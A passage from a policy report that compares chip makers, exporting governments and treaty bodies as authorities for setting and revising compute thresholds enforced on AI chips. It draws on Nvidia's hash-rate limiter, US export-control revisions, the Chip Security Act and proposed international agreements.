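Nvidia did not repair the limiter until May, when it released an updated version in a new driver. Cards shipped from the middle of that month would require the driver, according to release notes quoted in HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. Nvidia also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Halving the speed of a 3060 Ti would cut it from about 60 million hashes a second to about 30 million. The restricted cards used new chip variants with a different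 hardware identifier, and Wccftech reported that they would therefore reject the older, unrestricted firmware.

Nvidia applied its new limit only to newly manufactured cards, not to cards that people already owned. Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* quotes the company as saying that the limited cards would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label. This was fair to existing customers and avoided a dispute over updates that miners would have had good reason to refuse. But it meant that identical-looking cards had different limits depending on when they were made.

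In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia's network. It demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limit from its cards' firmware, and threatened to publish what it had taken. Nvidia confirmed on March 1 that the intruder had taken employee passwords and some proprietary information, and had begun leaking material online. The leak included two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Criminals soon used the certificates to make malware look like genuine Nvidia programs. There is no public evidence that the thieves obtained the key that signs the cards' firmware. If they had, they could have signed firmware without the limit, and the cards' startup checks would have accepted it.

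Nvidia kept the limit, but it lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a way of confirming transactions that needs no mining. A driver that Nvidia released the following month no longer applied the limit. Within 20 months, the company had chosen the number, extended it to more cards and abandoned it, without needing anyone else's approval.

The limiter is encouraging evidence that a chip maker can act quickly, but weaker evidence that its restrictions would be secure. Nvidia only had to recognize one well-known algorithm on one card, which is much easier than adding up the operations in a training run across thousands of chips, and miners still got around the first version within weeks.

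### Why makers might set the numbers

The strongest argument for giving chip makers this authority is that they can revise a threshold quickly. Nvidia replaced its failed limiter in about three months, while BIS took a year to make its first major revision of the AI chip controls. Makers can also deliver revisions through the firmware and driver updates they already release regularly, which most customers install for ordinary reasons such as fixing bugs.

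Chip makers also know things that a regulator would have to learn. Nvidia designs the links between its chips and operates several hundred thousand of the chips itself, so it could probably produce the missing analysis of bandwidth limits sooner than a government agency could.

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls leading US chip firms "uniquely positioned" to research on-chip mechanisms. The mechanisms it discusses include a bandwidth limit that the exporter could update, so that a policy would not have to rely on the same assumptions about AI training for a whole generation of hardware. The exporter is often the chip maker or a company that sells its products.

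But CNAS's argument is about who should develop the technology, not who should decide how much training is too much. An engineer at Nvidia may know exactly how much a slower link would delay a 10^26 FLOP training run. Finding out whether the resulting model would be dangerous requires testing models, and whether the danger justifies the restriction is a political question.

### Why their control is risky

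Nvidia earns its money by selling chips, and a strict limit on what they can do makes them less valuable. The mining limiter shows that a maker may still restrict its own products to protect a market it cares about. A maker in charge of compute thresholds might set them in ways that have little to do with safety, such as being lenient with its largest customers or selling higher limits as a premium feature.

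Commercial interest can also affect the facts that a chip maker reports. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that there was "no evidence" of anyone smuggling its AI chips to China (The Wire China, *To Track or Not to Track*). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and he may have learned more in the 18 months between the two statements. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of having spent years boosting profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

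A single signing key is also a single point of failure, and the GeForce case included both a mistake and a theft. If a maker accidentally signed firmware with no compute limit and released a corrected version the next day, an owner could decline the correction. Unless the chip also needed an expiring license, it could then run without the limit for the life of the hardware.

A maker must also obey the government of the country where it is based. A US administration could order Nvidia to lower a limit for foreign customers, or perhaps persuade it to do so without a formal order. Nvidia and the administration are already in close contact. Huang told the senators that President Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive in November 2026, and that Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. These contacts were not about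 firmware, but a foreign data center that depended on Nvidia's signature would have reason to wonder whether Nvidia or the US government had chosen its limits.

Other governments can also put pressure on chip makers, and their demands can be hard to reconcile with Washington's. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia's representatives over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip it sold in China. Days later, a senior US official said Washington was exploring software or physical changes to help track chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

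Nvidia can set limits only for its own products. When it restricted cryptocurrency mining in 2021, AMD, its main rival in graphics cards, said it would not block mining or any other use. If Nvidia capped training at 10^26 FLOP and AMD capped it at 10^27, a developer planning a run between those sizes would have a reason to buy from AMD, which would give Nvidia a reason to raise its cap.

Google is a harder case because it designs AI chips and uses them in its own data centers. If chip makers set the thresholds, Google would set the compute limit for its own models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report that Google already tracks the location of its AI chips to guard against theft.

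### Nvidia's public and private positions

Nvidia has publicly rejected part of what such a role might require. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, it argued that its chips do not and should not contain controls that let someone disable them remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the company released the statement in English and Chinese, a week after Chinese regulators summoned it.

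Nvidia's main argument in the statement is that a built-in off-switch gives every attacker the same target. Its example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read users' messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. The company accepts monitoring and update software that works with the user's knowledge and consent.

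This is a good argument against secret controls, and a fairly good one against an operating license that a single provider can withhold. It is weaker against a published limit that nobody can trigger remotely. Nvidia's mining limiter was such a limit. The company announced it and labeled most of the affected cards, though owners had no approved way to turn it off. Nvidia's firmware signing key is also a single point of control, whether or not the chips have a kill switch.

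In December 2025, Nvidia announced the monitoring software it now calls Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on their own computers, and it reports on the condition of their chips. Nvidia described the software as optional and said it could not change how a chip was configured. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool would help them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

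Nvidia turned Fleet Intelligence from an optional service into a condition for some customers in about a year. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted. It can provide evidence about which firmware a chip is running, but only on the two newest generations, which excludes the H100, and it cannot enforce a threshold. Some customers may still welcome it. An executive at a computer supplier with business in Malaysia told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

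Nvidia may have been more confident in private that chips could be tracked than its trade association was in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "potentially infeasible". On November 12, MIT Technology Review published *Nvidia privately confirmed it could track chips to fight smuggling*, based on an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a cosponsor of the bill. According to a summary of the article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Foster said Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this".

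Foster is an interested party. He said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions. But other evidence supports him on feasibility. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had built such a feature and demonstrated it privately. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop".

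Locating a chip is much simpler than counting the operations in a distributed training run, so this doesn't show that Nvidia could enforce a FLOP limit today. But it does weaken the case for leaving technical judgments to chip makers. If a company's trade association publicly doubts that something can be done when the company can already do it privately, a regulator needs its own engineers to make those judgments.

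### Choosing a number and signing it

A chip maker could hold the signing key without choosing the thresholds. Suppose an outside authority decides to lower a limit from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. It sends the decision to Nvidia, whose engineers confirm that the request is authentic, put the new limit in a file, then test and sign the file. Nvidia contributes its technical knowledge and its update channel, while the authority is responsible for the limit. The authority could send the same instruction to rival makers, which would remove the incentive to compete by offering looser limits.

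Nvidia's public position on export limits is close to this. In its November 30 announcement, it expressed confidence in Congress and the administration to set "appropriate limits" on which chips companies may export and in what quantities, and to adapt those limits as technology advances. But those limits apply to sales, and Nvidia has not offered to sign government-chosen limits on what a chip may do after a customer buys it.

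A chip maker that only signs thresholds, without setting them, could still sign an unauthorized one for a favored customer. Requiring the maker to publish every file it signs would help outsiders catch errors, but a maker that wanted to cheat could leave a file out. Splitting the signing key among several parties would address cheating more directly.

Delay is harder to police. A maker that disliked the cut to 10^25 could say that the new file needed another three months of testing, and sometimes that would be true. The authority could set a deadline, but without engineers who understood the firmware, it could not easily tell whether the maker was being careful or stalling.

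## Exporting governments as the authority

The US government has set numerical limits for AI chips since 2022 and has revised them several times, so it has more practice setting thresholds than any other candidate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the limits under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a company that ignores them can face large fines. The limits determine which chips a company may sell to China and some other countries without a license, but they have little effect on what a buyer does with a chip afterward.

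### The October 2022 tests

BIS released its first rule for advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license for China if it met two tests:

- It could exchange data with other chips, not counting ordinary memory, at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

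Nvidia's A100, then its main data center chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its NVLink connection carries 600 gigabytes a second. Both figures are so close to the thresholds that the government seems to have set them with the A100 in mind. The government had already sent Nvidia a letter in August 2022 requiring licenses to sell the A100 and the newer H100 to China.

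BIS said China was using such chips for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. The chip tests took effect on October 21, two weeks after their release, and BIS invited public comments only after issuing the rule. It would review most license applications with a presumption of denial. The same rule set a much lower threshold of 8 trillion operations a second for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

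BIS judged each chip's speed by the highest figure its manufacturer advertised. Its data transfer rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed rate, so a chip whose firmware limited it to 400 gigabytes a second would still need a license if new firmware could raise it to 600.

That wording is awkward for on-chip governance. CNAS wants a bandwidth cap that the exporter can update, but the 2022 test would have judged such a chip by the highest bandwidth its cap could be raised to. To allow sales of chips with adjustable limits, a government would have to judge each chip by its current setting and make sure that only an authorized party could change it.

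### Chips built to fit under the line

Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 whose NVLink carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but fell below the data-transfer threshold, so it needed no license. Nvidia said that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. The H800 followed in 2023. It was based on the H100, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the speed threshold. Nvidia also cut its links to 400 gigabytes a second.

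Good engineers could work around the slower links. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which was competitive with leading US models, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers had written much of their software to make the best use of the limited bandwidth.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had already closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the data-transfer test and keeping the speed score, now called total processing performance (TPP). Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a license regardless of its data-transfer speed, which covered both the A800 and the H800. The agency's reason, quoted in Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 thresholds were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

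The revision also introduced performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. This was meant to stop buyers from assembling many small, efficient chips into the equivalent of one large restricted chip. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 now came under the same controls as one with a TPP of 4,800. A second, less strict category covered chips below those levels if they had

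- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just below the 2023 thresholds of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, and its area of about 814 square millimeters gives a density of about 2.9. The H20 needed no license, although it had faster memory than the original H100 and kept NVLink's full speed of 900 gigabytes a second, which the government no longer measured. Fast memory and links matter a great deal when a finished model is writing answers, so the thresholds limited the H20 much less for running models than for training them.

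### Letters, trade talks and the H200

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have capped the total processing performance that most countries could import at roughly the equivalent of 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, with exceptions. It would also have controlled exports of the parameters of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, days before companies had to comply with most of it.

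The government restricted the H20 without writing a new public rule. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the chip now needed a license for China, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made the H20's own bandwidth the threshold for other chips. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

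About three months later, Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to trade talks over rare-earth minerals. In August the administration agreed to issue licenses in return for 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25%. BIS put the decision into a rule about five weeks later. The rule kept 4,800 as the TPP at which a chip needs a license, but BIS would review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X, with about 20,900, both meet these limits. The rule also required an independent US laboratory to test the chips before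 shipment, and capped each product's total shipments to China at half the amount shipped to US customers.

| Date | Earlier position | New position | Who decided, and how fast | Main prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | No specific test for AI chips | License needed at 600 GB/s and a score of 4,800 | BIS; in force after two weeks | Chinese military use of AI and supercomputers |
| October 2023 | Both tests had to be met | TPP of 4,800 alone, or a lower TPP with high density | BIS; a year after the first rule | Useful chips just below the first thresholds |
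| April 2025 | H20 needed no license | License needed for the H20 and chips matching its bandwidth | Government letter; 18 months after the previous revision | Risk of use in Chinese supercomputers |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales blocked | Licenses available, with 15% of revenue to the government | Trump administration; three to four months after the letter | Trade talks |
| January 2026 | Presumption of denial for H200-class chips | Case-by-case review below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s | President, then BIS; five weeks from announcement to rule | President's decision to allow H200 sales |

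In at least three of these revisions, officials seem to have first decided whether China should have a particular chip (the A100, the H20 or the H200) and then chosen thresholds that separated it from similar chips. This can work for regulating sales, because only a few products are important at any time and each has known specifications. It helps little in choosing a limit on training compute, because a training run has no published specifications and a regulator would have to decide in advance how capable a model may become.

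The revenue shares also give the government a financial interest in permissive limits, much like the chip maker's. At 25%, a billion dollars of sales brings in $250 million. If a future administration could sell foreign customers a higher operating limit, it would still have that interest after the chips were delivered.

Even a strict licensing policy can let through a lot of computation. The Commerce Department approved licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million sought, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It was unclear how many had arrived. If all were H200-class chips performing 10^15 operations a second, they could in principle complete 10^26 operations in about 32 hours. A real cluster would run less efficiently, but the TPP limit does not prevent a buyer from attempting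 such a run.

### The computer limits of the 1990s

The US government had faced the problem of an aging computer threshold before. During the 1990s it rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a calculated maximum speed, and required licenses for exports above certain ratings. In October 1995 President Clinton announced limits for around 50 countries, including China and Russia. Civilian buyers there could get computers rated up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual license, and military buyers up to 2,000.

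Congress became unhappy with this arrangement after news that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American computers. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to those countries and gave agencies ten days to object. The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days.

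Meanwhile, ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to reach the limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop computer by surrounding it with tanks and joking that the US government considered it a weapon. Clinton announced higher limits that July, but the waiting period kept the notification level at 2,000 until the following January.

| Announced | License limit for civilian buyers in the China and Russia group |
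|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months on average. But the increases were uneven: it did not change for nearly four years, then rose five times in 30 months. In 2000 Congress cut its own review period from 180 days to 60. At the average rate of increase, a limit would fall about 30% behind during a 180-day wait and about 9% behind during a 60-day one. Both gaps are small compared with the effect of leaving the limit unchanged for four years.

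So the lack of a schedule for revising the threshold was a bigger problem than Congress's review. Nobody had to reconsider the number until products were about to cross it, and by then manufacturers were pressing for relief. Revisions also only raised the threshold, following what was widely available, on the reasonable view that the government could not control a computer that people could buy anywhere. Availability was a separate question from whether a 190,000 MTOPS computer was any safer in 2002 than in 1995.

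MTOPS poorly measured what a machine could do in practice, and buyers could link many small, unrestricted computers into a powerful cluster. In 2006 the United States replaced it with adjusted peak performance, which counts 64-bit floating-point operations and gives extra weight to processors designed to work on many numbers at once. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, and the government later raised that repeatedly too. An on-chip mechanism that could accept a new number but not a new unit could not have applied the 2006 limit.

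### What the Chip Security Act would add

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to carry a governance mechanism, mainly to stop smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. According to Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), BIS misses many of them because most of the chips are made outside the United States and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

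Huizenga (2026) offered a detailed version of the act, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, on June 28, 2026, as an addition to the House's annual defense bill. It would direct the Commerce Secretary to require that covered chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism need not be in the chip and could be a periodic inspection, a statement from a trusted US-headquartered company, or a ping test, which estimates a chip's location from the time a signal takes to travel between it and a trusted server.

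CSET's researchers judged that only physical inspections and ping tests were currently sufficiently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping tests. They still saw inspections as a useful follow-up because ping tests have serious limitations.

Under Huizenga's text, the Secretary would report to Congress within 210 days of enactment, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. The requirements could vary by region and by company. The Secretary could also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and compel anyone involved in designing, selling or distributing the chips to supply the information.

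The act would cover chips classified under the control-list entry that BIS created in 2022, along with related entries and similar products. If BIS revised the TPP thresholds in that entry, it would also change which chips needed the mechanism. The Secretary would have to adjust the definition "routinely" so that it covered only products designed or marketed for data centers.

The Secretary would also assess whether the mechanisms needed improvement, including how much it would cost to defeat them, within two years of enactment and annually for three years after that. Within two years of completing an assessment, the Secretary could require stronger mechanisms. If the act became law in December 2026, a requirement from the first assessment might arrive as late as December 2030. That delay may be tolerable for location checks, which more efficient training doesn't make obsolete. But a compute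 threshold revised at that pace would be out of date by a factor of 64 if the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months.

The Secretary could waive any of the requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The waiver is for cases in which the mechanisms unduly burden US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and in which existing powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the rules. The Secretary would have to give Congress at least 30 days' written notice and a detailed quantitative analysis, but the text gives Congress no special power to block the waiver during that time.

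Nothing in the act may "be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a device outside an approved area. The act also doesn't direct the Secretary to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. These clauses prevent anyone from citing the act as an order to impose such requirements, but they don't forbid the requirements themselves. Another clause preserves any enforcement powers the government has outside the act.

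The later assessments must examine methods for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of covered chips, the one phrase that points toward control over use. A Secretary might read it as permission to study limits on training, but it would be a weak basis for imposing a 10^26 FLOP cap, because the rest of the text is about finding diverted chips and a cap that slowed or stopped a chip would hinder its functions.

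### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by voice vote on March 26, 2026. The previous week, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, and the case gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July 15, senators planned to include the bill in a package of amendments to their own defense bill, despite opposition from the technology industry, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. In November, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that spying allegations involving Nvidia had made new chip legislation more likely (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

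Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled his support on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the act to the final defense bill. As of December 5, 2026, the act was not yet law, and its final wording could differ from the June version.

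The MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, and the AI Overwatch Act would join it. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Congress would regain a review period for computer exports, though half as long as the 60 days it settled on in 2000. The earlier review applied to changes in the general threshold, but this one would apply to licenses, so lawmakers could debate particular sales without examining the thresholds behind them.

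### From a sales limit to an operating limit

US law already contains a threshold for clusters, though no chip enforces it. The October 2022 rules restricted exports to Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. At Nvidia's published speeds, about 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. But the restriction applies to the seller, who needs a license to supply the system if it knows where the chips are going. A buyer who lies, or who adds chips later, can exceed the threshold, and the chips will still run at full speed.

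To turn such a number into an operating limit, a government would need to control the chip's signing key or have the power to order the maker to use it. The government could make an on-chip limit a condition of an export license. Existing law might allow this for chips that already need licenses, and the condition would apply before the maker shipped them.

Changing the limit after export is harder. Huizenga's text would let the Secretary require stronger mechanisms "at the time the product is exported" or moved between foreign owners, but it does not explicitly let the Secretary order new firmware for a chip that stays where it is. Commerce could order Nvidia, a US company, to sign a lower limit, but it could not directly order a data center operator in Malaysia to install it. To get the lower limit installed, Commerce would need expiring operating licenses, an agreement with Malaysia, or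 a threat to cut off future chips.

Setting different limits for different countries would also require knowing where each chip is. Otherwise, a chip sold to Malaysia with a 10^26 limit might keep that limit after being moved to China, where the limit would be 10^25. The Chip Security Act's location checks could help, so the act might become a foundation for operating limits, though its current purpose is much narrower.

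The U.S. government would need separate authority over chips in the United States. Huizenga's text, as is natural for an export law, excludes those chips, and so leaves out the data centers of several leading AI developers. An operating limit with the same exclusion would restrain a company in Malaysia but let American companies train models of any size. That might suit a government that mainly wants to stay ahead in AI, but as a safety measure it would miss many of the training runs most likely to produce new dangers.

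### How fast, and answerable to whom

Governments can change export controls quickly. The United States restricted the H20 by letter and reversed the decision about three months later, and it turned the H200 announcement into a rule in five weeks. The October 2023 revision took a year, but that included consulting technical advisers and answering 43 public comments on 78 topics.

Some companies asked for more warning before new rules took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay to the 2022 controls would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and equipment. Commenters also complained that only a few specialists could understand the first rule. The agency disagreed but simplified the chip entry anyway, which is a reason to invite comments even when they come late.

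The main argument for having a government set the thresholds is that it can be held to account when it gets one wrong. Officials work under a statute, publish most of their rules and must answer to elected lawmakers, whereas Nvidia could abandon its mining limit without explaining itself to anyone outside the company. Companies can also lobby openly for a change, and voters can remove the politicians responsible.

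In export control, however, these checks are weaker than usual. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary federal requirements for public rulemaking and from most court review. Huizenga's text would extend those exemptions to the chip security program, although it also requires proposed regulations and public consultation. The government sent its letters to Nvidia without any public process, and investors learned of the H20 restriction from the company.

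License decisions are also confidential by default. Outsiders got a detailed account of the approvals for China only on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish them, as the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced. The approved buyers included Tencent, with 150,000 chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000. Both appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, but some recipients were added to that list only after their licenses had been approved. Mast's release shows that lawmakers can expose these decisions, but it came too late to influence them. A foreign data center whose operating limit had been changed in secret also could not count on a US committee chairman to take an interest.

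### China's answer to the H20

China, as a buyer, had no part in setting the US thresholds, but it has shown it can refuse the chips. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The agency pointed to calls from US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. The Chip Security Act had been introduced that May.

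Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and China published no evidence of one in the H20. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the chip, and within weeks Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to pause work on it. In September, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By October, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was saying that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95% to zero.

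China probably issued the summons partly to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips, and not only out of concern for security. But the US proposals made the accusation easier to believe. If a chip really did accept new limits signed on Washington's orders, Chinese officials would have a much stronger argument, because they could cite a real function rather than invent a hidden one.

The dispute continued after the United States relaxed its terms. According to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200s to China and has told investors not to expect revenue from the country. Faisal adds that Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. When the new chip measures moved toward the Senate defense bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

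Chinese companies applied for millions of American chips, and smugglers find plenty of customers. But the Chinese government has the strongest reason to object to foreign control, and it can push buyers toward domestic chips that the US government cannot update. Smuggled chips would also be a poor substitute for official sales from the US point of view, because their owners would have good reason to avoid updates and inspections.

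BIS acknowledged in 2022 that its chip controls were unilateral, and said it would replace them if the relevant multilateral group adopted controls of its own. The proposed Chip Security Act addresses foreign competition through the yearly assessment and the waiver. For operating limits, though, a waiver would solve the commercial problem by removing the restriction. The case for letting American chips match foreign ones would grow stronger as other countries produced more good chips.

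The United States could try to reassure buyers by promising never to lower a limit below some minimum, or never to change one without a year's notice. Such a promise would give some reassurance to an ally with a long record of cooperation, but very little to China as long as the United States could order a new signature on its own. It could then break the promise within weeks, as it did with the terms for the H20.

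## Treaty bodies as the authority

A treaty could make such a promise more believable, because no government could then change the limits alone. States would give an international organization authority over the limits, and its rules would determine who can propose a new limit, who votes on it and when it becomes binding. Several groups have drafted plans of this kind, with starting limits that differ by a factor of up to a thousand, but no government has adopted any of them.

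### Starting numbers

The lowest limits come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains the full text of a proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

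The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban further training above 10^23 FLOP on models that already exist when it takes effect. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as best guesses.

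Their definition of a FLOP also accounts for number formats. It counts either the total operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic therefore gets no extra operations.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent extinction from AI for at least 20 years but starts with much higher limits. So does Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the figures:

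| Proposal | Training regulated above | Training banned above | Clusters regulated above | Clusters banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second) | No limit given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Keep the Future Human | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^20 FLOP per second |

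If the largest training runs of 2026 use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would block even runs a hundredth that size, while a cap of 10^27 FLOP would allow runs about three times as large as today's largest.

The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* would constrain developers before its training cap did. A cluster at that limit, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, would need more than three years at full speed to reach the cap of 10^27 FLOP. If the treaty body raised the speed limit tenfold, a developer could reach the cap in under four months, even if the cap stayed the same.

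### Who could change them

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that could halt large training runs. A governing body, either international or made up of trusted states, would set the FLOP limits, certify the hardware that enforces them and oversee the authorization of firmware updates. The paper gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling.

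One proposal for keeping the limits current is to convene an expert panel regularly and give regulators the power to act quickly. Experts could estimate how fast training methods are improving. But the panel would also need a voting rule, a start date for its decisions and a policy on states that reject them, and the proposal doesn't specify any of these.

A body that controls both the limits and the firmware can check that an update doesn't weaken enforcement before chips accept it. But states would have to trust the hardware it certifies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that rival states may suspect hidden backdoors even in an openly published design. One remedy is to give each device two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. However, if one processor accepted a revised limit and the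 other rejected it, the chip could stop working.

The same report proposes an international body to standardize the hardware, oversee its production and decide which chips need it. The proposal leaves the policy goals open, so it includes no initial training limit. For changes to the ruleset, the report considers both unanimous approval by designated states and a supermajority. Keep the Future Human proposes that an international agency agree on limits with the signatories, and that these limits then take legal force in the signatories' countries.

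Scher and colleagues give much more detailed rules. Their agreement has a technical body, led by a Director-General, and an Executive Council that initially consists of only the United States and China. The Director-General proposes changes to the thresholds, and either council member can veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a FLOP threshold or the permitted cluster size immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

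The draft is less clear about changes that aren't urgent. It sets no deadline for deciding on them and doesn't settle whether they take effect unless somebody vetoes them or only once both governments approve. The difference matters because a government that wanted to avoid a public veto could simply not respond.

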